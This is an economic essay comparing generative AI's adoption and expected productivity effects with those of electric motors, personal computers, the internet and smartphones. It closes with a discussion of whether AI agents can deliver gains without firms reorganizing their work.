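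Owners had good reason to wait, because scrapping a working plant rarely paid and electricity from central stations became cheap only after about 1914. In the 1920s firms built many new plants and could design them around individual motors. Employers also had more reason to save labor, because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the surge came from these changes happening together.

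Electricity's share of factory power would therefore have been a poor leading indicator of productivity growth. It rose from under 20% to over 50% in the first two decades of the century, but manufacturing TFP hardly grew in the second. Its level was also a poor guide to the size of the gains. By 1930 Japan had electrified its factories more completely than the United States, and Britain had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet manufacturing TFP grew by 4.3% a year in Japan in the 1920s, and by only 1.9% in Britain from 1924 to 1937. Ristuccia and Solomou compared five countries in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* and found no general productivity bonus from electric power. Electric motors probably made large gains possible, but how much a country gained depended on what its firms did after adopting them.

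### Computers and the internet

IBM released its personal computer in August 1981, and by 1984 a quarter of American workers used a computer for their job. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimate that US output per hour grew 1.56% a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.06% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.56% again from 2004 to 2012.

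Solow's puzzle arose partly because computers were a small share of GDP and of the capital stock, which Triplett (1999) lists among the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. If computers account for 1% of costs and firms add 20% to their stock of them each year, computers raise output growth by only 0.2 percentage points. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated a contribution of 0.21 points for 1980 to 1992. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) report that computer prices then fell faster, by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, and that businesses responded by buying far more. The yearly contribution of hardware to growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 points.

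Growth accounting can divide the productivity acceleration of the late 1990s between the use and the production of information technology (IT). Use contributes when workers have more computers, software and communications equipment per hour worked. Production contributes when IT producers, such as chip manufacturers, become more efficient, which raises national productivity even if their customers gain nothing. The table compares Byrne and colleagues' estimates with those in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) and with Oliner and Sichel's, as published by the San Francisco Fed (2001).

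| Source | Periods compared | Rise in annual growth | From using IT | From making IT | Share due to IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Fed | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | 1.04 points | 0.45 | 0.37 | 79% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.21 points | 0.61 | 0.34 | 79% |
| Byrne and colleagues | 1974–95 and 1995–2004 | 1.50 points | 0.37 | 0.36 | 49% |

The last row has a lower share mainly because it includes the years after 2000, when most of the extra growth came from efficiency gains outside the IT industry. Those gains may have been a delayed return on the computers of the 1990s. Basu and Fernald, in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, studied 40 US industries and found that those that added the most IT between 1987 and 2000 tended to have the largest pickup in TFP growth afterwards. After accounting for that earlier investment,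 they found a smaller pickup in industries that were adding IT quickly in the 2000s, as the J-curve would predict. *ICT as a general purpose technology*, a study of American companies, found that IT investment elsewhere in a firm's industry at first lowered the firm's productivity and raised it five years later.

Computers are the best historical evidence that adoption can come before productivity gains, but businesses invested in them before households bought them. In one sample cited by The New York Review of Books, about 40% of businesses had invested in computers by 1977, four years before the IBM PC. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), 20% of adults under 65 used a computer anywhere in 1984. A quarter of workers used one at work. If about 70% of adults under 65 had jobs, those workers made up 17 or 18 of the 20 percentage points, so hardly anyone used a computer only at home.

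Home internet use didn't give early warning of faster productivity growth either. Bick, Blandin and Deming date the mass-market internet from 1995, and it took two years to reach 20% of adults. Output per hour had already grown by 2.7% in 1996, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 0.8%. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year over the next decade, and by 2001 it had raised its forecast to 2.7%. An economist who compared internet use with the first official figures would have seen a new Solow paradox, even though the economy was booming.

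### Smartphones and social media

Facebook opened in 2004 and Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. By 2017 Facebook alone had 202 million American users, and the sums they wanted in exchange for giving it up suggest that many valued it highly. Measured by users or hours, this was one of the fastest adoptions of a technology on record. Over the same period, growth in output per hour fell by half, and it averaged 1.5% a year over the business cycle from 2007 to 2019.

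In 2013 Byrne and colleagues adapted Solow's remark to an age of "massive connectivity" and suggested that the productivity gains might come after a lag, as they had with the PC. They had not come by 2019. Productivity has grown faster since then, and smartphones could still be given the credit, but if the lag can be any length, no productivity figures could disprove the theory.

These technologies differed from computers mostly in who used them and who made them. People used social media largely in their free time, which can make them better off without raising output per hour. Economists who think GDP missed these benefits mostly agree that they arose outside the market. The United States also gained less from making the devices. Manufacturers moved much of their production abroad, and the share of US business output from computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70%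 from its peak in 2000. The contribution from making IT dropped from 0.72 points a year to 0.28.

Smartphones may still have raised productivity. IT as a whole accounted for more than a third of productivity growth between 2004 and 2012, and growth might have been even lower without phones. But a forecaster who took heavy consumer use as a sign of faster growth would have been wrong for over a decade.

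### AI at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years from each one's first mass-market product. The table uses their revised AI figures.

| | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, for work | | 25% of workers |
| Generative AI, for work | 31% of workers | 41% of workers |
| Computers, any use | | 20% of adults under 65 |
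| Internet, any use | 20% of adults under 65 | |
| Generative AI, any use | 45% of adults under 65 | 56% of adults under 65 |

AI's lead over the PC in speed of adoption is less certain at work than overall. The February 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 27% of workers used AI and concluded that it was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. The published version, with revised figures, found that AI was spreading faster.

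The comparison is uneven because early computer users needed expensive hardware and early internet users needed a modem and a contract with a provider, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Buying a PC was also a bigger commitment than trying a chatbot, which takes a few minutes. Counting PC adoption from 1981 may make it look too fast, because some of the workers who used a computer in 1984 were probably using machines their employers had bought before 1981.

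Where people use the technology may matter more than how fast it spread. By the calculation above, nearly nine in ten computer users in 1984 used one at work. In mid-2026, 45% of workers used AI for their job. About 74% of adults under 65 have jobs, so roughly 33 in every 100 used AI at work, a little over half of the 62 in 100 who used it at all. AI began with a much larger share of leisure users than the PC, though a smaller share than social media.

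### What the productive cases had in common

| Technology | Available from | Extent of use | Annual growth in output per hour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1883 | Over half of factory power, 1919 | 1.1% (1909–19), 5.6% (1919–29), manufacturing only |
| Personal computers | 1981 | 25% of workers, 1984 | 1.6% (1974–95), 3.1% (1995–2004) |
| Social media and smartphones | 2004 and 2007 | 202 million US Facebook users, 2017 | 3.1% (1995–2004), 1.5% (2007–19) |
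| Generative AI | 2022 | 62% of adults under 65, mid-2026 | 1.5% (2007–19), 2.4% (year to the third quarter of 2026) |

Electric motors and computers raised productivity after businesses had bought them in quantity, at rapidly falling prices, and had reorganized their work. AI prices are clearly falling rapidly too, and businesses are buying AI in quantity, accounting for most of the recent growth in OpenAI's revenue. AI is also spreading widely. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than IT, and Bick, Blandin and Deming find that AI use is spread more evenly across occupations than computer use was in the 1980s.

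There is much less evidence of reorganization. Most executives report no effect on productivity so far, and only about a third of workers in one survey felt properly trained. AI therefore looks more like the computer of the late 1980s than the smartphone. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that we should expect both great promise and disappointing statistics while an economy restructures. They may be right, but smartphones also showed great promise alongside disappointing statistics, and no productivity surge followed.

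### Whether agents can skip the redesign

The delay may be shorter for AI agents. People had to rebuild their work around motors and computers, but an agent can use the software a firm already has, read its existing documents, and follow instructions in ordinary English. An insurer could give an agent a claims clerk's login and a written procedure, and have it process claims the next day. The insurer wouldn't have to wait for an old building to wear out before reorganizing, and the agent could do part of that work, for example by writing software that connects two departments.

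An insurer that replaces a clerk with an AI agent and changes nothing else is like a factory that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor. If every claim still waits two days for a manager's signature, customers get their money hardly any sooner. To gain more, the insurer has to decide which claims need no signature, who is responsible for a wrong payment, and how to check thousands of decisions a day. Johnston and colleagues' evidence on organizations that use Codex is consistent with this.

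The analogy understates the gains from agents. A motor that replaced a steam engine saved mostly fuel, while an agent that replaces an hour of a clerk's work raises output per hour even if the procedure stays the same. The gain is smaller the longer someone else spends checking the work. Agents should therefore raise productivity soonest in work that is quick to check, such as code that can be tested, and later where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

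Comparing new companies with established ones could provide an early test of how much reorganization agents require. In the 1920s, firms got the full benefit of electric motors in new plants, which had no shafts and belts to keep. Similarly, a company founded in 2026 starts without old approval steps. If agents need little reorganization, established companies should gain about as much from them as new ones do.
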